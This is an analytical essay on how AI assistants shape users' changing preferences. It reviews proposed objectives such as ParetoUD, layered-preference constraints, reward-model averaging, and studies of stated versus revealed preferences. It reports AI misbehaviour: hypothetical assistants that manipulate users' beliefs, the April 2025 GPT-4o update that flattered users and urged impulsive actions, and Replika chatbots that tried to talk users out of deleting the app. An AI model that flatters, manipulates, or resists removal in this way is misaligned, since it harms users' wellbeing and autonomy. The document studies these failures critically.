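Both objectives require an estimate of how the user would have changed without the system, which nobody observes. Social media researchers have compared recommendation algorithms with a chronological feed, random posts and no platform at all, and the amount of influence they find depends partly on the comparison.

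The remaining option is to pick one reward function and treat it as correct, whatever the user's current state. Carroll and colleagues call this privileged reward, and they include coherent extrapolated volition in this category along with methods that correct for cognitive biases, such as the restaurant model. The classification is fair, since the restaurant model privileges Alice's undiscounted utilities and Yudkowsky's proposal privileges a better-informed self. Carroll and colleagues accept a privileged function that leads to good behaviour, but choosing it requires a normative judgement. Even a function that looks reasonable can do harm, since an assistant whose designer privileges Derek's ambition will again turn him into a poet who hates poetry.

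These judgements can depend on facts that the model leaves out. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. While tired, she scores a nudge to exercise at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she scores nudges at 100, including those she would get when tired. Her scores match Bob's, and the nudge changes her in the same way, so any rule that uses only the model's structure must treat the two alike. Many people would want the assistant to nudge Diana but not to convert Bob. A designer who agrees has to consider facts outside the model, such as whether the system changed the person's mind with falsehoods.

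### Acting only if every version of the user would accept it

Carroll and colleagues suggest their own objective, which they call ParetoUD. A policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD") if

expected total under R_θ with the policy ≥ expected total under R_θ with inaction, for every cognitive state θ the user could reach

The system picks a passing policy that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one reward function and at least as good by all the others. The rule never compares one version's scores with another's, so it avoids the problem of the user who moved from 5 to 25.

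The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. After taking up either career, Taylor would prefer it to the other, but every version of Taylor thinks that remaining stuck is worst. The assistant may therefore encourage either career. The rule doesn't determine which one, and Taylor would come to approve of whichever the assistant chose.

The next table gives the best policy under each objective for Bob, who starts with his original opinions, and for Derek.

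| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user's at each step | Convert him | Do nothing |
| Myopic | The user's at this step only | Do nothing | Make him a poet |
| Final | The user's at the end | Convert him | Make him a poet, then stop at the last step |
| Initial | The user's at the start | Do nothing | Make him a poet |
| Natural shifts | What the user's would have been without the system | Do nothing | Make him a poet |
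| Constrained real-time | The user's at each step, with no influence allowed | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Privileged | One chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every one the user could have | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Under final reward, the assistant stops encouraging Derek at the last step because he then goes back to wanting to be a poet and approves of the time he spent as one.

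These examples are all toy problems with invented scores, in which the system knows every reward function and how the user will change. They show that each objective can fail or can forbid everything, but not how often either would happen with real users. Carroll and colleagues ran no experiments with people. They argue that perfect knowledge makes the problem easier, so choosing an objective would still be difficult even if a system could read its user's preferences without error.

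ParetoUD recommends doing nothing in both cases in the table, which looks safe, but it would also leave Diana on the couch. As with Bernheim and Rangel's ranking, one contrary verdict is enough to stop it from favoring an option. It is stricter in that even versions of the user who never come to exist can object. If the assistant could turn Alice into someone who despises vegetables, that imaginary Alice can veto an offer of salad. The more ways a system can influence its user, the more vetoes it faces and the less it may do.

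The rule also depends on what counts as inaction, which Carroll and colleagues intend to represent a world without the system. In that world, Alice would probably order her fast food herself. By that standard, an assistant that delays her order is interfering, and the Alice who is asking could object, even though refusing looks like doing nothing and matches what she first asked for.

An assistant's policy can be objectionable even if every version of the user approves of it. According to Carroll and colleagues, ParetoUD would have the assistant make Charlie anxious enough to aim for three units of water. Every version of Charlie would rather drink two units than one, so none objects. The anxiety doesn't count against the policy because each version judges from his own cognitive state, and the anxiety in that state is the same whatever the assistant does. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge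 that their reward functions can't directly score a change from one reward function to another. The researchers would need meta-preferences to express the obvious complaint that Charlie did not want to become someone who worries about water.

### Averaging a person's selves

An average would let the assistant act when the selves disagree. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, develops this idea for people making decisions that will change what they value. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a later blog post, says that he wrote the book after a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. His current values might favour staying childless, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. He proposes to treat himself as a group of past, present and future selves, and to combine their utilities as a group might combine its members' views:

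overall utility of an outcome = (past weight × past self's utility) + (present weight × present self's utility) + (future weight × future self's utility)

where the weights add up to 1. The person then chooses the option with the highest expected overall utility. A summary of the project from the University of Bristol compares this to pooling the judgements of climate scientists about future sea levels.

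Suppose a woman is deciding whether to adopt. In the past, when she wanted to travel, she rated childlessness 9 and adoption 2. She now rates them 6 and 5. If she stays childless, she will later rate that life 7, and if she adopts, she will later rate life as a parent 9.

| Past weight | Present weight | Future weight | Staying childless | Adopting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 6.9 | 5.6 |
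| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 7.4 |

All three sets of weights seem reasonable, and they lead to different choices. Pettigrew regards the choice of weights as the main question, but it is hard to see what would settle it. If the present self sets the weights, it can give itself the most weight. If each new present self does so, an assistant may refuse to order Alice's fast food on Sunday and order it on Friday, which restores the reversal that the average was meant to resolve. Carroll and colleagues similarly object that reassessing the weights at each decision could produce inconsistent plans, even if the weights always seemed sensible.

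They also doubt that anyone can separate the weights from the utilities. When Bob scores conspiracy theories at −100, he may already have taken into account that he would enjoy them later. Adding his future enjoyment to the total would then count it twice. The woman's 7 and 9 are also hard to compare, because they come from two different future selves. If becoming a parent would make her more enthusiastic about everything, part of the 9 reflects that enthusiasm rather than the value of adopting.

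That error may be tolerable when a person is making her own decision, but it is more dangerous in an assistant that can shape her future selves, because any weight on their utilities rewards the assistant for making them easy to please. Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's framework is an important step forward, but they note that he was writing about people's own decisions and paid less attention to whether outside influence had made a preference illegitimate. In later work on nudges, Pettigrew proposed that people should agree that a nudge is beneficial both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as a generalisation of that test. It would rule out converting Bob, who objects beforehand, but a test that requires both judgments to be favourable doesn't help when they conflict.

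### Limiting conflict between layers of preference

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) criticise ParetoUD for being so cautious that it would probably often recommend inaction. They think an assistant will influence its user's preferences whatever it does, so designers should limit that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. Their model separates preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity (the standards and commitments a person lives by) and abstract values. Alice's craving for a burger and her commitment to her health would belong to different layers, and the system would not merge them into one ranking.

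The model also separates the assistant's actions from the way it presents them, such as how it frames options, because designers choose the presentation and it can change what people want. The system tries to improve its estimate of the user's well-being over the whole interaction, but it may use only policies that satisfy certain constraints. One, called inner coherence, limits the conflict between the layers. If D(t) measures how much they disagree at time t, then

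D(0) + γD(1) + γ²D(2) + … ≤ ε

where γ determines how much later conflict counts and ε is the most conflict the designer will allow. Kanwal and Tran suggest several ways to measure disagreement. One is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities with which each layer would choose each option. When measured in bits, it runs from 0, for identical probabilities, to 1, for layers that would never choose the same option.

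This example uses two of Alice's layers, her short-term wants and her values. On an ordinary day, her short-term wants would choose fast food 70% of the time and her values would choose it 30% of the time, so the divergence is 0.12. On a stressful day, the figures are 90% and 10%, and the divergence is 0.53. If the weekly cap is 2 and there is no discounting, a week with two stressful days totals 1.66, which is within the cap. A week with three stressful days totals 2.07, which exceeds it.

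Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the disagreement the system may induce, but the formula adds up all disagreement, including any the user already had. If Alice has three stressful days for reasons unrelated to her assistant, the assistant breaks the limit unless it reduces her inner conflict. It could do that by helping her resist fast food, or by persuading her to care less about her health, which would bring the layers into agreement just as well. A cap on how much the assistant adds to her inner conflict would match the stated aim better, though it would require an estimate of how much conflict she would have had without the assistant.

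The other constraints are supposed to prevent such abuses:

- Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied the user may be with the whole course of events when she looks back at the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast her preferences may move from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity forbids the system from making her factual beliefs less accurate, on average, where those beliefs shape her preferences.
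- Empowerment tells the system to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

Reflective endorsement would not protect Alice from an assistant that soothed her, because by the end she is content. Epistemic integrity would forbid false reassurance, but the assistant could still distract her or change the subject whenever she worried. Most of the protection must therefore come from bounded influence, which adds up the gap between her actual and baseline preferences at every step. If the assistant shifts her preferences by 0.1 and the shift lasts 100 days, it uses 10 units of its allowance, while a shift of 1 that disappears after a day uses only 1. A lasting improvement, such as learning to enjoy exercise, therefore uses far more of the allowance than a brief manipulation. A separate limit on the gap at any single step could, however, rule out the larger shift.

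Kanwal and Tran leave the limits, the measures of distance and the baseline policy for later work. They suggest that a human tutor might be a suitable baseline for an educational system, and concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They present the proposal as a sketch that defines what a system should measure and control. They have not built such a system or shown that it could infer the four layers from a person's behaviour.

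A cap limits conflict even when it isn't bad for the person. Suppose Alice has grown content with fast food, and the assistant sees a blood test showing that her health is getting worse. Telling her would make her beliefs more accurate, but it would also set her values against her cravings again and could push total conflict over the cap. Saying nothing would keep the total low and satisfy epistemic integrity, as long as her beliefs became no less accurate. Reflective endorsement would count against the silence only if she later found out about the test and minded not being told.

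## Chatbots: what users say they want and what they reward

Chatbot developers learn about users mostly from what they do at single moments, such as giving a thumbs-up, choosing between two answers, or asking for honest feedback in the settings. A user may ask in her settings for frank criticism of her essays, then give a thumbs-up to an answer that calls one of them brilliant. What the chatbot learns from her depends on how its developers combine these signals.

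### How a reward model averages away a conflict

Developers call the scoring function that they fit to raters' choices a reward model. It is usually a language model that they have altered to output a single number, r, for any answer to a prompt. They adjust it until the numbers fit the comparisons they have collected, using the formula

probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

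Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time, and an answer one point ahead should win 73% of the time.

Suppose the essay writer compares flattering reviews with candid ones 40 times, 30 in the evening and 10 in the morning, because she uses the chatbot more in the evening. In the evening she is tired and prefers the flattering review 80% of the time. In the morning she wants to improve the essay and prefers the candid one 80% of the time. Flattery wins 24 + 2 = 26 of the 40 comparisons, or 65%, so the best-fitting reward model scores it 0.62 points higher. That gap represents a mild preference for flattery, which she doesn't have at any time of day. If half the comparisons had come from the morning, the two scores would have been equal.

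A reward model that also received the time of day could put flattery 1.39 points ahead in the evening and 1.39 behind in the morning. But most reward models receive only the conversation, and developers fit them to many people's ratings, so her morning ratings look like noise or another person's preferences.

The next stage of training can turn a mild average into something close to a rule. Developers train the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving far from the model they started with. If that model was equally likely to flatter or to be candid, the best policy under the penalty is to flatter with probability

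1 / (1 + exp(−0.62 / β))

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1 the chatbot flatters her 65% of the time. With β = 0.1 it flatters her 99.8% of the time, and the candid reviews she wanted in the morning have almost disappeared.

### Two choices against a written prompt

A developer could avoid some of this by asking each user what she wants. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang compared asking people what they want with watching what they choose. They had 267 American adults choose between lotteries in 13 pairs, then write a prompt telling an AI how to choose for them. The participants then made 13 similar new choices, and the experimenters checked how many of these Claude Opus 4.5 could predict. Real money depended on the AI's choices, so people had a reason to write good prompts.

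| What the AI knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Choices in two easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices were enough to match the written prompt if they came from difficult pairs or from pairs designed to reveal inconsistency. An observer learns little from easy pairs, because nearly everyone chooses the same way. All 13 choices together outperformed the prompt by a statistically clear but small margin, less than half a question in 13.

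The AI-written prompts did about as well as the participants' choices, so a written prompt can contain the information. The participants left it out of their own prompts, which averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI's. They described their preferences poorly, but this doesn't suggest that they wanted one thing and chose another.

Prompts were least accurate for people whose choices were inconsistent. Someone might take a sure $30 over an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair divides the probabilities in the first by four, so a person who maximises expected utility would choose the same way in both. Ellis and Huang gave each participant four opportunities to show a reversal of this type. Among people who showed no reversals, prompts and choices predicted about equally well. Each reversal lowered the accuracy of predictions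 from the prompt by 4.1 percentage points and from choices by 2.6. Relying on what people write instead of what they choose therefore loses the most accuracy for those with the most inconsistent preferences.

They may not realise it, either. When participants had to hand their decisions to one of the two AIs, 56% of those for whom the choice made a difference picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than guessing. Those who chose the AI with their prompt believed on average that it did better, although it did worse.

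A system that receives both a prompt and a user's past choices has to weigh them, and the weighting depends partly on the model. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed it 49% of the time. A user who switches between these chatbots may change which signal counts for more without being told.

### Stated priorities and ratings in PRISM

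Two chatbot answers can differ in many more ways than two lotteries can, including tone, length and accuracy. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined ratings of real answers in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated how important seven attributes of an AI were to them, including factuality, safety, creativity and helpfulness. They then held about six conversations each. At the start of each conversation, up to four language models answered the same message, and the participant rated every answer out of 100.

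If stated priorities describe what people reward, someone who puts safety first should reward safer answers more than other people do. To test this, Chen and colleagues tried three measures of how safe each answer was. The last column of the table gives the average increase in the reward for an attribute, in rating points, when a participant's relative priority for it was one standard deviation higher.

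| Measure of an attribute | What it uses, in the case of safety | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| One feature of the text | Phrases that express caution | 0.00 |
| A mixture of twelve text features | The mixture that best predicts how safe people find an answer | 0.33 |
| Other people's perceptions | How safe other participants found answers from the same language model | 0.85 |

Users' stated priorities matched their ratings when an attribute was measured by other people's perceptions, but not when it was measured by a single text feature. The text features were poor measures of the attributes. For example, cautious phrases had almost no association with whether participants found an answer safe. A researcher who used only those features would have concluded that people don't reward what they say they value, when the mismatch came largely from the measure.

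The match with perceptions is real but modest. A fuller calculation of the uncertainty gives a range of 0.15 to 1.13 around the 0.85. The perceptions also describe the language model that produced an answer, not the particular answer, and models that seemed good in one respect tended to seem good in all of them. To check for this, Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the wrong attribute. The effect vanished, so the result is not just a preference for better models.

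Length mattered much more, though the survey had no question about it. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher. How much people cared about length could not be predicted from their priorities among the seven attributes, but it could be from their written comments. Participants who asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. People's behaviour tended to match their stated preferences when those were about something as concrete as length. The program that searched the comments missed around four-fifths of such requests, so this is evidence about explicit requests only.

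Personal information didn't help much in predicting what an individual would prefer. A model fitted to everyone's ratings put pairs of answers in the right order 65.8% of the time. Adding neither a person's stated priorities nor preferences inferred from their other conversations improved this. The largest gain from any personal information was 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 from a better model of people in general.

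### Why the two studies do not pick a winner

The two experiments seem to conflict on how much an AI can learn by watching people. The AI learned something useful about a person's taste in lotteries from two choices, but almost nothing about their taste in answers from half a dozen conversations. This is probably because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, so a past choice nearly answered the next question, whereas every conversation in PRISM had a different subject. Chen and colleagues found that people do differ stably in how much they value length, but six conversations were too few to measure this. Estimates from two halves of the same person's conversations barely correlated.

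Both experiments also judge a signal by how well it predicts another immediate response. That test is reasonable for lotteries, where people's preferences are unlikely to change between evening and morning, but it would be wrong for the essay writer. Her past ratings predict that she will reward flattery tonight, so a system that flattered her would score well. Ellis and Huang leave cases of present bias to later research and note that a person's true preferences may be unclear in such cases.

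The results are more useful for working out which mismatches are real conflicts. When a user's settings ask for concise answers but she rewards long ones, she may have described her preferences badly, or the developer may have measured conciseness badly. Asking her a specific question, such as "Was this too long?", could easily settle which. If she says the answer was the right length but she still wants shorter ones in future, the developer has some reason to think her preferences conflict.

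### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The company said the new version was sycophantic, and that it not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI first attributed this to relying too heavily on short-term feedback and not accounting for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

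In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer 1.5 points ahead. If the ratings have half the weight of the main signal, the candid answer wins by 0.25 points. If they have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.5. Changing the weight is enough to reverse the result, even if nobody's opinion of either answer changes and no one at the company wants a flattering chatbot.

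OpenAI's usual checks missed the problem. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive results. It later called that decision wrong and said that it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

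The episode is good evidence that optimising for approval in the moment can produce a chatbot that its developer considers bad for users. It is weaker evidence that individual users have conflicting preferences. OpenAI did not report that the people who had pressed thumbs-up later regretted it, and those who complained may have been different people. A company could test for such conflicts by showing users a sample of answers they had approved a week earlier and asking whether they still approved.

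### Endorsement on reflection

Developers now write down how a chatbot should handle such conflicts. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic instructs Claude to attend to a user's immediate request, the goals behind it and the user's long-term wellbeing, while respecting the user's right to make decisions about their own life. Under the constitution, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case Claude should simply supply it. But if the person has said that they want to become a better programmer, the same help may work against them.

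OpenAI's corresponding document, the Model Spec, handles this mostly through rules about particular behaviour. It tells models not to flatter users or agree with them all the time. Since October 2025, it has also told them to support users' ties with other people and to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the chatbot. Both documents state what the companies intend, and a model can fail to follow either.

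The reflection test extrapolates a user's preferences only slightly. It works best when the user has already said what she wants for herself, as the aspiring programmer has. Otherwise, the chatbot has to guess what she would endorse, and that may depend on when she reflects, as it does for the person who resolves at bedtime to exercise.

A long relationship with a chatbot makes the test harder to apply. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that people are likely to see themselves as having relationships with AI systems that remember them and act for them, and that these relationships will change what they want. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean aligning a system with someone's goals while allowing for how the person and the system influence each other. They ask whether such a system should cater to its user's present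 self or challenge her for the sake of her future self, and how it should weigh the wellbeing of the two selves against each other.

Kirk and colleagues give no formula for the weights, but they describe what goes wrong if the future self gets none. They call it "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social and emotional cues to win short-term rewards, such as high ratings or longer conversations, at the expense of the user's psychological wellbeing. One of their examples is sycophancy. Another is the companion app Replika, whose chatbots have tried to talk users out of deleting the app. They suggest that a system could instead put small obstacles in the way of asking for help, so that people keep their skills, and could use honest argument to help people who want to change their habits.

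Their second dilemma is how people can keep making their own choices while a chatbot shapes what they want. The chatbot may have partly produced a user's sincere approval, as with the Alice whose assistant soothed away her worries about her health, so that approval is weaker evidence than a new user's. Kirk and colleagues present an argument, supported by earlier research and users' accounts, and they call for studies of real relationships over time. Most experiments on how people respond to computers have lasted a single session.

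### Training one model on both sides of a conflict

A developer who doesn't want to choose a side in advance can train a chatbot to take either. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, do this with what they call preference-paired fine-tuning. Each training example contains one situation x, two opposed preferences p₊ and p₋, and a suitable answer to each, y₊ and y₋. The training minimises

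λ₊ × [−log π(y₊ | x, p₊)] + λ₋ × [−log π(y₋ | x, p₋)]

where π is the probability that the model gives the answer, and the two λs set how much each side counts. Because the preference is part of the input, the model can learn both answers without averaging them. For the essay writer, p₊ might be "wants encouragement" and p₋ "wants criticism".

To test the method, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 4,652 everyday dilemmas with two to five options each. The dilemmas set risk-taking against caution, competition against collaboration, intuition against analysis, and immediate against delayed gratification. Human judges checked 200 of them and agreed with more than 98% of the labels for which side each option favoured. The next table shows how well Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, picked options that suited the preference named in its instructions.

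| Training | Correct when told to favour one side | Correct when told to favour the opposite side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 48% | 55% | 52% |
| Examples of one side only | 94% | 64% | 79% |
| Examples of the opposite side only | 67% | 88% | 77% |
| Both sides, ordinary fine-tuning | 90% | 83% | 87% |
| Both sides, paired fine-tuning | 92% | 86% | 89% |

Most of the improvement comes from having examples of both sides, and the paired method adds two points. It added more for the other two models tested, although for one of them an existing method came within two points of it. The 96.67% accuracy in the paper's abstract comes from another dataset, which covers sycophancy among other behaviours, and ordinary fine-tuning on both sides also scored 96.67% there. The abstract also gives 44.76% as the improvement in matching individual users, but in the detailed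 results that number appears as one model's score.

The experiments show that one model can act on either of two opposed preferences, depending on which it is given, but not how to decide which one to give it. Wang and colleagues propose inferring the preference from a little of the user's history, three items in their experiment. If the essay writer's last three conversations took place in the evening, the model will infer that she wants encouragement and give it to her in the morning too. A language model also generated the dilemmas, and the test didn't include any real person's changing preferences. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't yet track a user's preferences over time.

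As with a feed, the developer could let the user switch between the two preferences herself. The developer would still need a rule for when she asks for criticism in the morning and encouragement that night, but the system would at least have a record of both requests.

### Letting a user's inner voices talk

*InnerPond* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that lets users work through the conflict themselves. It draws on Dialogical Self Theory, which treats a person as a collection of inner voices that can talk to one another. The program asks someone who is torn between two careers about her personality, values and plans. A language model then generates roughly ten voices for her, with names such as "Myself, Seeking Stability", and the program shows them as lotus leaves on a pond. She can edit, add, delete or move voices, question one alone, or have two discuss a topic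 while she watches or mediates.

The researchers wanted the voices to coexist, and they designed the program to avoid picking a winner. They first considered a group chat in which the voices would argue, but dropped the idea because a debate implies that somebody has to win. They also wanted every voice to receive equal attention, so all the leaves start the same size and colour.

Seventeen people in South Korea, with an average age of 27, tried the program in sessions of about two hours, and all but one gave another interview two weeks later. One participant said that one side usually dominates in his head, but that with the program he could see both more evenly. Another watched two of her voices talk and realised that she could pursue her values by entering policy contests as well as through a job. But some voices were tiring. One participant's hesitant self kept returning to the same anxieties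 and seemed unlikely to offer a solution.

Jeon and colleagues built the program to explore how people experience such a dialogue, not to measure whether it works. They had no comparison group, so a long conversation with a friend or an evening with a notebook might have done as much. Their participants also faced a single large decision and had time to think about it. Someone who has to get up at six every morning can't spend two hours on a discussion among her selves each time, but she could hold one on a Sunday to settle on a rule.

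A program that writes a person's inner voices can also attribute to her thoughts she doesn't have. Participants deleted only about one voice each on average. One man at first denied a voice that worried about his lack of expertise, then accepted that it might be part of him. He may have discovered a real anxiety, or the program may have talked him into one, and we can't tell which from the interviews. Armstrong restricted his synthesis to short hypothetical questions because of this danger, and two hours of conversation can influence a person much more than a short question does.

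Which future selves a chatbot simulates can affect what the user decides. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with 192 people aged 18 to 28 who were undecided between two options, such as becoming a doctor or an engineer. Some talked to a simulation that had an aged version of their face and a copy of their voice, and that spoke as if it were them thirty years after taking one of the options. People who met only one future self moved towards the option it had taken more than people who had only imagined their futures. Those who met both future selves moved in both directions. When the program added a future self who had taken a third path, which the program invented, such as becoming a professor of bioengineering, more people adopted a new alternative.

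An assistant that simulates only the user's future self as a doctor therefore steers the user toward medicine, even if everything the simulated doctor says is plausible. Simulating both future selves removes that bias between the two options, but the program's designers still decide which selves to include and how persuasive to make each one. InnerPond, for example, divides its voices evenly among those tied to one career, those tied to the other and those common to both. A user with nine reasons to take one job and one reason to take the other would see the two sides presented as more evenly balanced than that.
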